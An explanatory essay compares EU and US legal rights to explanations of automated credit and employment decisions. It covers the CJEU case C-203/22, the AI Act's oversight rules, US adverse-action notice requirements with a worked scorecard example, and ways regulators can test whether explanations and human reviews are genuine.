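If a bank's network in Vienna refuses a woman a loan, she can ask under the GDPR for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ordered the credit company to explain the check, but the city authority enforcing the order decided that the company had already told her enough.

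The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. The company had to show any information it considered a trade secret to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

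This ruling combines parts of both positions in the dispute about explanations. The Court accepted short explanations of the sort Zerilli and colleagues proposed. But it also required them to describe how the decision was actually made, so a respectable justification that played no part in the decision would not be enough.

To comply, the Viennese bank might tell its applicant that the network put her chance of default at 14%, above the 10% cut-off, and would have put it at 8% if she had missed one payment instead of three. A regulator can check this without interpreting the network's weights, by running her file again with one missed payment and seeing whether the result is 8%.

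It may still be incomplete. If a different postcode would have brought her estimate down to 9%, the bank would probably prefer not to mention that. With 20 inputs, the regulator could try changing each one, and then each of the 190 possible pairs. A computer can do this quickly, although the regulator has to choose which alternative values to try. If a language model had read her bank statements and a letter about her circumstances, the regulator would have no short list of inputs to work through.

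The bank can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an officer sign the refusal. In 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a person makes with help from a high-risk system. It entitles people to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give them that right. Until the high-risk rules take effect, the applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

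In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its software's decisions to customers who asked. The software had refused them credit cards despite their good credit records.

### The same loan in Ohio

A lender in Ohio would have to tell the applicant about the refusal within 30 days, and either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that her score was too low. Under the official commentary on the federal rules, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, even those whose connection to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. If a network marked her down for applying after midnight, the notice could just say "time of application."

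Even for a simple scorecard, the main reason can depend on how the lender looks for it. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80 and she scores 63:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
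| Payment history | 10 | 24 | 21 |
| Income | 25 | 22 | 38 |
| Time in job | 8 | 15 | 14 |
| Debts | 20 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 14 points behind on payment history and slightly ahead on income. Compared with everyone, her biggest shortfall is income, at 13 points. A lender using the first comparison would tell her that the main reason was her payment history, and a lender using the second would tell her it was her income. Both would be following the commentary, and their reasons would differ even though the scorecard is fully transparent.

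A network doesn't produce a separate score for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence with an explanation program. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give accurate and specific reasons, and that not understanding their own system is no defence. A circular is only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the applicant's right to reasons doesn't depend on the circular, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations.

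States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state had alleged, among other things, that Earnest's automated lending decisions put some groups at a disadvantage and that some of its refusal notices were inaccurate.

American regulators can test a notice the same way Austrian regulators can. If changing the cited factor alters neither the decision nor the estimate, the stated reason is probably false. The test is less reliable when factors are correlated or interact. Two missed payments and a recent change of job might each be harmless alone but together lead to a refusal, and the law doesn't settle which of them is the "principal" reason.

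### A person who understands the output

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and overrule or stop them. The text refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that developers don't have to explain the mechanism. An overseer can also learn much about a system's limits from test results. A doctor who knew that the pneumonia network had learned only from patients under usual care would know not to use it to send people home, even if she had no idea how it weighed asthma.

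Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 doesn't set a standard for how accurate an interpretation must be. A developer could claim to comply by giving overseers a picture that highlights the words or pixels the system supposedly relied on, even if the picture was misleading. Technical standards and court rulings may eventually close this gap. Nobody has enforced Article 14 against a developer, because it doesn't yet apply.

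California chose a simpler rule for employers. SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars them from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Such a rule ensures that a person takes part in the decision but not that they understand it, so a manager who approves every recommendation after ten seconds might comply.

Courts don't need to examine the software to recognise that a human review of its decisions was a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that they had heard the drivers' side.

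A regulator could also test overseers directly. If an officer overrules a bank's network in only ten of 1,000 cases, either the network is nearly always right or the officer isn't paying attention. The bank could find out which by planting 50 files with obviously wrong scores. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice.

This test works only for mistakes that a person can recognise. The bank presumably bought the network because it finds patterns that officers miss, so an officer who overrules it may be correcting an error or rejecting one of its most useful recommendations. The bank can find out which only by making the loan.
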